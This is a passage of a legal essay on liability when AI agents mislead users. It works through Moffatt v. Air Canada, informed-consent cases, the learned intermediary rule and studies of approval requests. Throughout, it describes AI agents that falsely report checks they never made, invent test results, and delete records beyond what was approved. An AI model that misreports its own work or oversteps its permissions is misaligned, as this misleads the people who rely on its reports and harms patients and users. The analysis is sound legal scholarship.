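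Known error rates are more useful as evidence of negligence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's argument that a company's errors can be defamatory whether a person made a mistake in writing the text or in building the technology that wrote it. It also cites a 1983 case about a phone book that misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The reasoning carries over fairly easily to people who rely on a false statement, although defamation law protects reputation. The UK statement similarly focuses on carelessness in the design, testing and deployment of a chatbot.

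Evidence that errors were foreseeable can also count against the user. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), which examines invented legal citations, argues that fabrication can be a calculable result of a model's design and input, and therefore a foreseeable engineering risk. It concludes that vendors might be held liable in the future, but that for now the main consequence falls on the lawyer who signs the filing, who can no longer claim that a fabricated case was unimaginable. A hospital could make the same argument against a clinician who had read about agents inventing checks.

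### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A Canadian tribunal has excused a customer from checking a chatbot's answer, though it did not find that anyone had been dishonest. On November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the airline didn't accept applications after travel, and the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy.

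Moffatt booked flights both ways at full price. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that they discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied on November 17, well within the 90 days, and spent months corresponding with the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

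British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, treated *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

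Air Canada's second argument was that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate, so relying on the chatbot was reasonable. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if he had had to pay the full fare. Air Canada's third argument relied on the terms of its tariff, but the airline never produced those terms.

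Moffatt had asked for C$880. The tribunal found that Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48 with the discount, including taxes and fees, and awarded the difference of C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. Air Canada wanted to deduct a C$200 coupon it had offered, but Rivers refused because there was no evidence that Moffatt had accepted it.

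This finding about reliance is quite generous, because the correct policy was one click away and the claim was for negligence, where a user's failure to check usually counts most. Rivers said little about what the airline had done wrong, and came close to inferring carelessness from the wrong answer. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers didn't describe what testing or supervision would have been adequate.

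### What *Moffatt* has led to

Commentators disagree about how much the decision matters. In a mailing-list message sent within days of its publication (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though worth discussing as the first of many. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers it both a milestone and an incremental step from older cases about pre-programmed tools. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* presents it as establishing that companies are liable for what their AI systems say on their behalf, though a small-claims tribunal can't establish that for the courts.

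Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, are more careful and describe it as a potential precedent. They set it beside the Munich ruling against Google, in which the court rejected the argument that users can check AI summaries for themselves. (They also attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to Air Canada, although it was the tribunal's paraphrase.)

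The Hamm and Munich rulings, like *Moffatt*, hold a company responsible for its AI's statements, but neither involved a user seeking compensation for relying on one. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the Munich claimants were two publishers that Google's summaries had falsely linked to scams. They complained about what other people might believe. *Moffatt* is therefore still the most useful of the three on whether a user had to check, though it is the least authoritative.

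Moffatt's situation also differed from the clinician's. The chatbot only gave advice, and Moffatt bought the tickets. Moffatt was a consumer who had two conflicting statements from the same company, neither clearly more reliable, whereas the clinician was a professional and the allergy record was plainly a better source than an agent's description of it.

### The prescription under sections 311 and 552

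Under section 311, the patient would first have to show that someone negligently gave false information. The message was false, and *Moffatt* supports treating it as the hospital's own statement. If the hospital employs the clinician, it is in effect misinforming its own staff, and would usually be liable for the clinician's carelessness anyway. The message is harder to attribute to the developer, because it supplied a model and the hospital decided what to use it for. To show negligence, the patient could point to the hospital's decision to let the agent report an allergy check without a record that the check had been done.

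The patient is also clearly someone whom a wrong allergy report would put in danger. The report led to the order, and the order led to the reaction. The clinician relied on the agent's message when approving the order, but whether that reliance was reasonable is much less certain. The agent reported that the check was complete, but the record was easy to open and a mistake could be dangerous. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would give considerable weight to whether the system had shown its sources and uncertainty, and the agent's message showed neither.

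If a court found the clinician's reliance unreasonable, the patient's claim under section 311 would fail. The patient could still sue the clinician for negligence, and might be able to sue the hospital for ordinary negligence in deploying the agent. The judges in *Garcia* disagreed about this kind of ordinary negligence claim. The dissent would have allowed it for physical injury caused by a false statement, without requiring proof of reasonable reliance.

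Section 552 would matter if the clinician had to compensate the patient and then tried to recover the money from the vendor that sold the ordering agent. The vendor supplied the information in the course of business, and the clinician's loss would be financial. Hall writes in *Negligent Misrepresentation in Minnesota* that a supplier is liable only to a limited group that it means to guide, or knows the recipient will guide, and only for the kind of transaction it has in mind. A clinician using the agent to order drugs probably belongs to that group, but a court might not regard a prescription as a business transaction.

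Even if it did, the clinician would have trouble showing that it was reasonable to rely on the agent's message. The clinician would normally owe the patient damages only for carelessness, which here would be trusting that message. Section 552A denies recovery to someone who was careless in relying on a false statement. Under Connecticut's rule, a clinician who was 40 percent at fault could recover 60 percent of the payment, and one who was 60 percent at fault would recover nothing.

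## Does an approval count if it rested on false information?

Approving an action usually means giving up the right to complain about it. A patient who agrees to an operation can't sue the surgeon merely for making the incision, and a shop owner who agrees to have files deleted can't object that they are gone. The outcome is less clear when the person agreed only because someone told them something false or left out something important. Courts have worked this out most fully in medicine, through the doctrine of *informed consent*, which requires a doctor to explain the important risks and alternatives before treating a patient.

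### What a patient has to know

The leading American case is *Canterbury v. Spence*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1972. Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk with back pain, had spinal surgery in 1959. His surgeon, William Spence, did not tell him that about one percent of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied that it was no more serious than any other. A day after the surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralyzed from the waist down. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later.

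Most American courts at the time judged disclosure by what doctors customarily told their patients. The D.C. Circuit rejected this test because it would have let the profession decide how much patients could know. It held that a doctor must disclose every *material* risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant in deciding whether to go ahead. Materiality depends on both the severity and the likelihood of the harm, so a doctor may have to disclose even a very small chance of death or disability. The doctor must also explain the alternatives and what will probably happen without treatment, but can leave out dangers that are common knowledge or that the patient has already discovered. Jurors can judge materiality without medical experts, because people without medical training can see why a patient might care about a one percent risk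 of paralysis.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs. Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a risk of 9 to 10 percent that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, and routinely kept quiet about this risk because most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen caused severe injuries.

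The justices added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. They took this from an Australian case in which the risk was blindness in one eye and the patient was already blind in the other. They also held that the doctor must make the information understandable, which "bombarding the patient with technical information" or routinely collecting signatures doesn't do. In a later case, *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court left it to the profession to judge which alternative treatments are reasonable enough to discuss.

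According to lecture slides by Pope, at least 20 American states use a reasonable patient standard and at least 20 use a professional standard. Critics of the patient standard complain that doctors may not know what a patient wants to be told, while critics of the professional standard think it defeats the purpose of letting patients decide (Kohn, 2024). If courts used a professional standard for AI agents, companies could defend a poor approval request by showing that their competitors' requests were just as poor. The patient standard seems better suited to a new technology whose customs the companies are still setting.

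### Proving that the truth would have changed the decision

Under *Canterbury*, a patient who wasn't told about a risk can win only if the risk materialized and caused harm, and if disclosure would have led to a refusal. Hindsight and bitterness could easily distort the patient's own testimony about that decision, so the D.C. Circuit asked instead what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided.

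In *Montgomery* the justices asked what Mrs. Montgomery would probably have done if she had been warned. The Scottish courts had found that she would still have gone ahead with a normal birth, but they had considered only the very small risk of a grave injury to the baby. The Supreme Court held that they should have considered the much larger risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, which was an emergency for the mother too. The obstetrician had testified that Mrs. Montgomery would have asked for a caesarean if told of this risk, and the court accepted that evidence.

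How a claimant describes the missing information could matter just as much in a case about an AI agent. If the clinician had known that nobody had opened the allergy record, they would almost certainly have opened it before approving the order. But if the claimant complains only that the hospital did not disclose an error rate of one false report in 5,000, the claim would probably fail on causation, because many prudent clinicians would have approved the order even knowing that rate. The false statement about this patient's record is therefore a much stronger basis for a claim than the undisclosed error rate.

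A test based on what the particular person would have done could also hurt the clinician. The hospital could produce logs showing that the clinician approved nearly every request, including some with obvious warnings, and argue that a true message would have made no difference.

### Mistakes that cancel consent

Someone who agreed without knowing enough may still have given valid consent, despite the poor disclosure, or may not have consented at all. The Supreme Court of California drew this line for surgery in *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972). Ralph Cobbs's surgeon did not discuss the risks of his ulcer operation, which included a 5 percent chance of injury to the spleen. Cobbs's spleen was injured and had to be removed, and further complications led to another operation in which he lost half his stomach.

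The court held that a doctor commits *battery*, an unlawful touching, by performing a substantially different treatment from the one the patient agreed to. One of its examples is a patient who consented to exploratory surgery and was given a mastectomy. But Cobbs's surgeon performed the operation Cobbs had agreed to, which led to a complication he hadn't been warned about. The consent is still valid in such a case, and the patient has to sue for negligence.

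A patient who sues for battery rather than negligence does not need experts to show what doctors usually disclose and may win punitive damages, but the doctor's malpractice insurance might not cover the award. The deadline for a battery claim may also be shorter. In *Canterbury*, the patient had one year to sue for battery and three for negligence.

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* has a broader rule in section 892B, which the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1303. Invalid Consent* (2023) reprints alongside a model jury instruction. Under it, consent does not cover unexpected harm if the person who consented was substantially mistaken about the nature of the act or the extent of the harm to expect, and the other party knew about the mistake or caused it by a misrepresentation.

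Consent remains valid despite mistakes about other matters. In *Castagna v. Western Graphics Corp* (Court of Appeals of Oregon, 1979), Robert Castagna had let a company sell posters of him because, he alleged, it had falsely promised to pay him. He sued for invasion of privacy and lost because he had known how the company would use the picture and was mistaken only about payment. The court agreed that he might have a claim to be paid for modeling.

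The Oregon court also quoted a draft of the official comment on section 892B, under which a misrepresentation can cancel consent even if the party who made it did not know about the mistake it caused. This could help people misled by an AI, because an honest false statement can be enough to cancel consent, unlike in fraud.

Suppose a software company runs an agent that manages the shop owner's sales records. The rules would probably apply to that agent as follows.

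| What went wrong | Effect on the owner's approval |
|---|---|
| The owner approved archiving the records, and the agent deleted them | The owner never approved the deletion |
| The agent wrongly reported that the records were duplicates, and the owner approved deleting them | The approval does not cover the loss, because the owner was mistaken about the extent of the harm |
| The agent described the deletion correctly but left out a small, known risk of damage to other files | The approval stands, and the owner has to show negligent disclosure |
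| The agent wrongly reported that the deletion would lower the owner's storage bill | The approval stands, and the owner can sue only over the false statement |

If the false report about duplicates cancels the approval, the owner can sue as though they had refused. The owner's carelessness in believing the agent would then matter much less, because a victim's carelessness is generally no defense to an intentional wrong such as taking or destroying their property. But the company could reply that none of its staff intended to delete anything, and a court might well agree that the deletion was negligence at most. The theory also requires a second party, so an owner who installed and ran the agent alone can hardly accuse anyone of interfering with the records without permission.

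Jurors may count an approval that would be invalid under the Restatement. Sommers, who studied how the public understands consent, found that many people think someone who agreed because of a lie has still consented. A jury that agreed could hold the shop owner to the approval even after finding that the agent's report was false.

### What an agent would have to disclose

Under *Canterbury*, a patient needs to know the risks, the alternatives and the likely result of doing nothing. Similarly, an agent requesting approval would need to describe the exact action, its likely effects, whether it can be undone and whether a safer option exists. The user also needs to know which checks the agent has completed and which it has skipped. In the prescription case, this information is material because any reasonable clinician would care whether the agent had read the allergy record.

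The explanation can be short. The Supreme Court of California wrote in *Cobbs* that a patient does not need a "mini-course in medical science". Similarly, a clinician doesn't need to be taught how language models work, and the words "allergy record not opened" would have been enough.

Deciding who should provide the information is harder, because no one involved with an AI agent has exactly the doctor's role. The developer doesn't know what happened with one patient's order, but the hospital can have its software use the access log, rather than the agent's account, to show whether the record was opened. So it makes most sense for the hospital to be responsible for information about the particular order, and for the developer to tell the hospital about the model's general weaknesses.

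The duty would have limits, because the D.C. Circuit judged doctors by what they knew or should have known at the time. A hospital would not be at fault just because an obscure fact later turned out to matter, though an unread allergy record would not count as obscure in a drug-ordering system.

Information is also useless to a person who can't understand it. *Reimagining Informed Consent* (Koch, 2024) argues that the rules from *Canterbury* and *Cobbs* have failed to secure informed decisions, and that the law should pay more attention to whether patients understand. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports a three-day exercise with 30 experts, similarly concludes that a human in the loop is not enough. The person overseeing an agent needs the power and authority to intervene, access to the relevant facts, and a procedure for raising problems.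 The clinician could have refused the order. Their access to the facts is more debatable, since the record was available but the agent had reported checking it.

A user who understands each request may still not understand what the requests will add up to. Huang (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that people authorize tasks, software asks permission for single operations, and the harm appears only in the combined outcome. Someone might approve 47 reasonable steps without approving the result. This is presumably why surgeons ask patients to consent to the whole operation rather than to each cut and stitch.

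One objection in *Montgomery* was that consultations are too short for doctors to discuss the risks of treatment with patients. The justices replied that a legal duty was needed so that even hurried doctors would pause and have that discussion. With AI agents, the hurried person is usually the one giving approval, but the deployer often decides how many requests that person receives and how much information each one includes.

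A patient may also choose not to hear about the risks, and *Cobbs* and *Montgomery* both excuse the doctor from disclosing them in that case. A user who turns on automatic approval makes a similar choice. But the patient has not agreed to be lied to about the risks, so such a waiver should excuse silence, not false reports.

### Approving a risk to someone else

The comparison with medicine has an important limit. A patient's consent has legal force because the patient's own body is at risk, and only the patient can waive the right to complain about what happens to it. A clinician who approves a prescription puts someone else's body at risk. Even a well-informed approval therefore can't waive the patient's rights, and neither the hospital nor the developer can treat it as the patient's consent.

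Under *Cobbs*, the clinician resembles the doctor more than the patient. The court held that doctors need not mention the remote risks of a simple, common procedure, but must make the inquiries needed to tell whether it is unsuitable for the particular patient, such as asking about bad reactions to medication. A Californian court would therefore probably start with the clinician's own duty to find out about allergies, then consider whether trusting the agent's report was a reasonable way to do so.

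The clinician also depends less on the agent than patients do on doctors. The D.C. Circuit imposed the duty to disclose partly because the average patient knows little about medicine and has only the doctor to ask. The clinician has medical training and had a better source than the agent. The analogy works better for the shop owner, who risks only their own records and may have no practical way to check what a technical command will do.

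Informed consent is still relevant to how much blame the clinician deserves. In *Montgomery* the justices expected that patients who knew the risks would take responsibility for their choices. It would be unfair to expect this of someone who didn't know the risks. The clinician accepted the ordinary risks of renewing a prescription, but not the risk of sending an order that no one had checked for allergies. That is a good argument for making the hospital pay part of the damages the clinician owes, but not for reducing the patient's compensation.

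### What users know when they approve

The fullest evidence on failed approvals comes from software development. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 cases. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting often called "YOLO mode". In 31, including a few of the same cases, the approval request gave the user too little information to judge the action. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168 cases, and failures in the software that runs its commands contributed to 218.

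Automatic approval and uninformative requests raise different legal problems. People who switch on automatic approval, like a clinician who approves requests unread, have not relied on any particular statement. Zhong and colleagues think these users are often trying to escape hundreds of prompts per session. That makes the choice more understandable, but it doesn't make the approval misinformed.

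The 31 uninformative requests are closer to the medical cases. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. The user knows the command but not what it will do, like a patient who knows only the Latin name of an operation. Neither group shows how often users approve something because of a false statement, and public reports can't show how common these failures are in ordinary use.

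In some of the reports, the agent made false statements after the harm. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened 68 percent of the time and gave a false account 11 percent of the time, for example by inventing test results. A user who relied on such an account when approving the next action would be in much the same position as the clinician.

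For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Just under half (47.7 percent) said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. Only 31.8 percent said they check which file a request names. Most (76.6 percent) said they pay extra attention to dangerous requests, meaning those to write, delete or gain higher privileges, but a third said they had become less careful over time.

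The participants described their own habits, so they probably pay less attention than they reported. They may also overestimate their understanding. Of the 115, 73 percent believed they fully understood what their agents were doing, yet 62.6 percent sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. The participants were also volunteers from professional networks and social media, who may care more about permissions than most users.

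Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 percent of its requests. This alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Salerno and colleagues also describe a more worrying result from an experiment by Yan. When 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, they explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its task.

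Better requests seem to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. Each group of 20 volunteers saw a different kind of request. In one scenario, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent had copied raw invoice data into a file and now asked to send it. The recipient was approved and the file name looked ordinary, so nothing in the request suggested a problem.

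| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

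Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from rearranging it is uncertain. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The volunteers were unpaid and had nothing at stake, so clinicians might do better, though they might do worse at the end of a long shift.

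The results would still help a patient suing the hospital. If the hospital chose a one-line request when a fuller one might have prevented half of the bad approvals, it could not easily argue that its clinicians were properly informed. The hospital could answer that fuller requests take about twice as long, which adds up over a day of prescriptions. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions, so approval alone is weak evidence that the clinician understood the order.

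For the prescription case, the most useful part of the design is that separate software records what the agent does and never relies on the agent's own account. A claim to have checked the allergy record would therefore not appear as fact unless the agent had opened the record. But in a separate test the software detected only 89.2 percent of 120 violations, and a clinician would have no warning of the ones it missed.

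### A deceived customer's payment instruction

A very similar problem often arises in banking law, when fraudsters persuade people to send them money. UK banks generally have to refund payments that a customer did not authorize. If a customer made the payment because of a lie, the bank's liability depends on whether the instruction still counts as the customer's own.

The UK Supreme Court decided in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023) that an approval counts even if it rested on false information. In 2018 a fraudster who claimed to be working with the authorities convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that their savings were in danger. She instructed Barclays to send £700,000 in two payments to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The bank phoned before each payment to check that she had requested it and wanted to go ahead. She confirmed both times, and the money was lost.

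Philipp argued that the bank should have noticed signs of fraud and held back the payments. She relied on an older rule that a bank must not carry out an instruction from a customer's agent if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the agent is stealing from the customer. The court held that this rule protects customers from dishonest agents, whose authority doesn't extend to theft. Philipp had given the instructions herself, and they were clear, so the bank had to carry them out promptly and did not have to judge whether they were wise. The court let her continue with a narrower claim that the bank had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

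A company could cite *Philipp* to argue that a user's clear approval is binding whatever the reasons behind it, but the case is fairly weak support for holding a user to an approval that the deployer's own agent obtained with a false report. The fraudster was a stranger to Barclays, and the bank had told Philipp nothing false. An AI agent both makes the false statement and carries out the instruction, as if the bank's own clerk had told Philipp that the account in the Emirates was safe. Section 892B makes a similar distinction, since it cancels consent only if the party relying on the consent caused the mistake or knew about it.

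The justices left it to regulators and Parliament to decide whether banks should compensate victims like Philipp. Parliament had just passed a law requiring the Payment Systems Regulator to introduce reimbursement for many of these losses, and the rules took effect on October 7, 2024. They cover consumers, very small businesses and small charities that are tricked into using the country's main bank-transfer systems to send money to another UK account. The victim's payment firm must refund up to £85,000 per claim, minus an excess of up to £100, and the firm that received the money pays half of the refund. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000, but estimated that the lower one would still cover more than 99 percent of claims.

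The rules make an exception for customers who were grossly negligent, which means far more careless than ordinary negligence requires. The payment firm has to prove gross negligence, and can do so only by showing that the customer disregarded a specific warning, took too long to report the fraud, or refused to share information or involve the police. A standard warning that appears with every payment isn't enough. The exception doesn't apply to customers whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

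Under these rules, a small shop tricked into sending £50,000 to a fraudster's UK account would normally get back at least £49,900, even though the owner had approved the payment and could perhaps have spotted the trick. Philipp would have received nothing, because her money went abroad.

A similar scheme for AI agents could accept that the user had approved the action and still make the companies pay for most of the loss. Ignoring a general notice that AI can make mistakes would not count as careless enough to deny the shop owner a refund, but ignoring a specific warning that the agent had not checked for backups might. The payment rules themselves help little with an agent's errors, because they apply only to fraud. If an accounting agent misread an invoice and the shop owner approved a payment to the wrong supplier, the payment firms would owe nothing under those rules because nobody had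 set out to deceive the owner.

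## When does a professional's judgment shield the maker?

A company that sells a dangerous product usually has to warn the people who will use it. American courts make an exception for prescription drugs. Under the *learned intermediary rule*, a drug company meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor who prescribes the drug, and the doctor then decides what to tell each patient. If the same rule covered AI, a developer whose model misinformed a clinician could tell the injured patient that it had warned the clinician, whose job was to exercise medical judgment.

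### The origin of the rule

The phrase "learned intermediary" seems to come from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a 1967 decision by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court (later courts usually date it to 1966). Maxine Cornish had taken Aralen, a drug widely used for arthritis, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her eyesight. The drug harms the retina in a small percentage of patients. A medical journal first described the condition in October 1959. Sterling, the manufacturer, added retinal damage to its product information cards in 1960, but there was testimony that doctors did not regularly consult them. Sterling did not write to all doctors about the danger until January 1963, the month after Cornish stopped taking the drug.

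Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about a reaction that affected only a few unusually sensitive people. The court disagreed, because a doctor who knows about a rare side effect can watch for the symptoms and stop the treatment in time. So the learned intermediary was first a reason to make drug companies warn about more dangers, and only later became a defense. Sterling also blamed Cornish's doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature, but the court said that if Sterling had not made reasonable efforts to warn them, it was liable "regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done".

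Courts now give three main reasons for the rule. Prescription drugs are complicated, and doctors have the training to understand them. A conflicting warning from the company could undermine the doctor's relationship with the patient. Doctors also know the patient's history, so they can tailor the warning.

A company remains liable to the patient if its warning to the doctor is "inadequate or misleading", the Supreme Court of Texas held in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012). The patient must also show that a better warning would have changed the doctor's decision, which is often harder. In March 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for Eli Lilly against a man who had suffered a stroke because he couldn't prove this, according to Hollingsworth's *Non-Prescribing Treating Physicians and Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2026).

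The Texas court counted at least 35 states whose highest courts had adopted the rule or cited it favorably. The Drug and Device Law Blog's *Learned Intermediary*, whose writers openly favor the rule, now finds support for it in all fifty states.

### Exceptions and the dispute over advertising

The rule makes little sense if no doctor is really making a decision. Courts have therefore required vaccine makers to warn patients directly when a mass vaccination clinic has no doctor weighing the risks for each person. Under a broader exception in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a company must warn the patient if it knows, or has reason to know, that health-care providers won't be in a position to reduce the risk. Some courts also make an exception for contraceptives, partly because patients often choose them themselves and may discuss them with a doctor only once a year. A few have made one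 for drugs that a company promoted too aggressively.

Advertising has been more controversial. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), women sued over Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implant in the upper arm. They alleged that Wyeth had advertised it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* without mentioning that removal could be painful and leave scars. The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a company that advertises a prescription drug directly to patients may have to warn them as well as their doctors. Drug companies had spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising the previous year, so it was hard for them to argue that they couldn't reach patients. The court would presume that a warning was adequate if the company had followed Food and Drug Administration rules, but a patient could try to prove otherwise.

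Few courts have followed *Perez*. In *Centocor*, Patricia Hamilton alleged that Remicade, a drug for Crohn's disease, had given her a condition resembling lupus. The manufacturer's video for patients did not mention this side effect, though its package insert for doctors did. A jury found for Hamilton and her husband, and the trial court awarded about $4.6 million. The Texas Supreme Court reversed the award. Hamilton had chosen the drug with her doctor and started her first infusion before she saw the video, and her doctors knew about the risk. The court did not decide whether to make an exception for a company that intentionally misled patients.

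### Testing the reasons against AI

The argument from expertise works fairly well when an AI makes a medical claim, because a clinician can judge a recommended antibiotic against their own training. But that training doesn't help them detect a false report about what the software has done. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026), an article on misdiagnosis by generative AI, argues that when a model invents a convincing chain of evidence, the clinician is less able than the developer to detect the failure in realistic working conditions.

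The developer could object that the clinician in the prescription case would have found the allergy by opening the record. That is a serious point against the clinician, but it concerns a duty to check and has little to do with expertise, since a clerk with the same access could have found the entry. Drug companies don't get the benefit of the rule merely because a doctor could have looked something up, and Sterling lost when it made roughly that argument.

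The relationship with the patient is a better reason, because the clinician knows the patient and the developer does not. However, much of what a busy clinician knows about a patient comes from the record, and this patient's allergy had been added to it since the last prescription. The agent was therefore supplying knowledge that the doctor is supposed to contribute under the rule. *A New Intermediary*, an article by the law firm Winston & Strawn, suggests that the defense is stronger if an AI and a physician make the same recommendation. In the prescription case, they agreed only because the clinician had believed the agent.

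Tailoring is the weakest of the three reasons. A drug company can't know which patients will react badly, so it sends doctors a general warning, which they apply to each patient. An AI developer could similarly warn that its agent sometimes reports checks it hasn't made, but the clinician can apply that warning to a particular patient only by repeating the check. The hospital's software could identify the affected order much more easily from its access log.

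*Beyond Automation* (2026), an article on medical responsibility, calls the rule a useful analogy that becomes strained when a clinician can't realistically verify the system, or when proper oversight depends on arrangements the clinician doesn't control. Both conditions apply to many AI agents, though the first applies only partly to the prescription case.

A developer might have a better defense under the more general rule for companies whose products reach people through another business. In an earlier Texas case that *Centocor* discusses, a bottle cap flew off and hit a man named Alm in the eye. Alcoa had made the machine that fastened the caps, but a separate company, the bottler, ran it and sold the drinks. Alcoa could meet its duty to consumers by showing that the bottler was properly trained and warned, understood the dangers and was able to pass on a warning. Under this rule, the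 developer would have to show the same about the hospital.

This version seems fairer for AI because the company has to show that relying on the intermediary was reasonable, whereas in a prescription drug case the patient has to prove that the warning was inadequate. The developer would need evidence of what it had told the hospital about false reports and whether the hospital could do anything about them, and most of that evidence would be in the developer's own files.

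### When the intermediary has been misinformed

If a company leaves out a warning, the doctor still knows what they knew before, and a careful doctor may look further. A false statement, such as the agent's report of an allergy check, removes the reason to look further.

The learned intermediary rule is a poor defense for a company that is responsible for a false statement to the professional. The rule lets the company rely on the doctor's judgment because the doctor has the relevant facts, and it does not apply if the warning was misleading. In *Perez*, the New Jersey court made a related distinction between failing to tell patients about side effects and misinforming them. But the court was describing deliberate concealment by a company, and nobody deliberately concealed the patient's allergy.

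The developer may be liable even if its documentation warned the hospital about false reports. Sterling's product cards also contained the right information, but doctors didn't regularly read them, so the jury could still find that Sterling had not done enough. The AI agent's message also contradicts the developer's warning. A clinician who once read that the agent can make mistakes, and now reads that it has checked this patient's record, will probably believe the more specific statement.

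The developer could make a stronger reply by describing the patient's case as a complaint that it never warned anyone how unreliable the agent was. The Texas court applied the rule to all of Hamilton's claims, for fraud, negligence and inadequate warnings, because each depended on a failure to warn. The patient should answer that the agent reported a check it had not made, which would be wrong whatever the documentation contained. The rule also doesn't cover a claim that the software's design was defective.

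In the prescription case, the drug's manufacturer has the best claim to protection. If its label warned doctors about the allergy, a better label would not have helped a clinician who believed the patient had no allergy. The developer might be excused from warning the patient personally about the agent's error rate, but that shouldn't excuse the false report. The hospital can hardly use the rule, because it deployed the agent and has its own duties to the patient.

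The answer would change if the ordering screen had shown "allergy record not opened" and the clinician had approved the order anyway. The rule was meant for cases like that, where the clinician knows the important fact and makes a decision about it.

### AI behind the clinician and AI advising patients

Etkin and Joralemon (2026) give the fullest recent discussion of the learned intermediary rule and AI prescribing in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, a comment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June. They explain that the rule limits what a manufacturer owes the patient, while the doctor's own duties come from malpractice and informed consent law. A ruling that protects a developer therefore doesn't establish that the clinician was careless.

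Etkin and Joralemon write that the rule may still protect the developer from claims that it failed to warn patients when the AI assists a clinician, for instance by flagging drug interactions in the hospital's records system. They note, however, that scholars doubt whether a doctor can act as an intermediary for a system whose reasoning is hidden. When a chatbot advises the patient directly, the basis for the protection disappears because no clinician stands between them. What would replace it is unsettled, but they mention strict product liability and negligence as possibilities.

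The ordering agent is in the first group because a clinician approves each order, but it could move towards the second. Suppose the developer sees from the hospital's logs that clinicians approve most renewals within a few seconds. The developer would then have reason to know that clinicians were doing little to reduce the risk, and the Restatement's exception would support warning patients directly. This could be quite practical, since many patients know their own allergies. A text message asking the patient to confirm them before the order went out might have prevented the reaction.

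Etkin and Joralemon also mention a Utah pilot program in which an AI platform called Doctronic can renew certain prescriptions itself, but they leave it aside because it raises separate licensing questions. Because no clinician approves these renewals, a developer would find it very hard to argue that a professional's judgment had come between its software and the patient.

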